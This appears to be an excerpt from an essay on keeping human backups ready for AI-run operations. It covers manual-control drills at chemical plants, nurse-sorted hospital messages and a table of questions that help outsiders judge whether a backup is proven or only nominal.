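A proposal for chemical plants starts from the same worry, that operators will come to rely on the AI's picture of the plant until they can no longer manage without it. It would have each plant show that its staff could run it safely for 72 hours without AI, under stress and at short notice. At present AI mostly advises operators, by suggesting settings or sorting alarms, although it has controlled individual units for weeks at a time. Separate safety systems can still shut down the equipment.

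Under the proposal, staff could switch the AI off or limit it to giving advice in response to any of four problems: bad sensor data, erratic control, conflicting readings or a suspected cyberattack. The operator at the console could do this without waiting for the AI team, and the shift supervisor would decide how long the AI stayed off. The plant would set a target, such as stable manual control within 30 minutes, and use drills to test whether staff could meet it. It would also record how many mistakes staff made without AI and how many staff had taken part in a drill. When the AI returned, it would only give advice at first.

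The proposal offers no measurements from chemical plants, and its example of a team that takes much longer than expected to regain control is imagined. It also doesn't estimate what the drills would cost. Running a dangerous process by hand for three days could itself cause an accident, though a plant could reduce that risk by starting with a simulator, or with one unit for one shift.

The hospital could follow Bainbridge's advice by having a nurse sort one hour's messages each week without seeing the model's answers, which would take about 50 minutes. After a year, the nurses would have sorted about 260 urgent messages, nearly as many as the hospital used to vet its backup model. The hospital could then estimate the nurses' miss rate instead of assuming it. The nurses should take turns so that they all stay in practice.

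### Telling a proven backup from a nominal one

An outsider, such as a regulator, insurer or customer, usually can't test the backup directly, but can learn a lot from the operator's answers to a few questions.

| Question | Answer that suggests a proven backup | Answer that suggests a nominal one |
|---|---|---|
| When did it last do the real work? | A recent date, with the time taken and the load | The date of the last review of the plan |
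| What went wrong in the last test? | A specific fault and the date of its repair | "Nothing", or no records |
| What happens if everyone needs it at once? | A measured capacity | An average response time |
| Who is responsible for testing it? | A named person with time set aside | Several teams, or nobody |
| How would you know if it broke tonight? | An alarm that staff have tested | "We would get an email" |
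| Who has done this work by hand recently? | Names, dates and results | A job title |
| What did you stop doing once you had it? | A list, with reasons | Nobody has considered it |

Drill reports that list faults are a better sign than reports that list none. Each test at Facebook or Google was likely to find a problem, so an operator that reports years of drills without one has probably been running easy drills. But a fault that keeps appearing in the reports is a bad sign, because it suggests that nobody is repairing it.

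Written procedures are weaker evidence than tests. In August 2026, the California Public Utilities Commission noted that Waymo had supplied more information about keeping riders safe during disruptions, at the request of commission staff (CPUC, 2026). Such written information doesn't show how many riders Waymo could help at once.

An operator may have a legitimate reason to keep some answers private. Staffing figures can be commercially sensitive, and the details of a security drill could help an attacker. A regulator or an independent auditor could see the records and publish only whether the backup met its pass marks. If an operator won't show its records to anyone, outsiders have only its word that the backup is ready.

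After a real incident, an outsider can also compare the promised recovery time with the actual one and check whether the operator followed its planned procedure or had to improvise. Thoughtworks suggests looking at how much work stops when the AI fails. If a programming team's output halves as soon as its AI assistant fails, the company may have neglected its documentation and training.

A regulator with enough authority can ask for a demonstration. If the regulator chooses the day and the type of fault, the operator can't prepare for only that case. At the hospital, an inspector could ask a nurse on a busy morning to sort the next 30 minutes of messages, with the model still running in case she fell behind.
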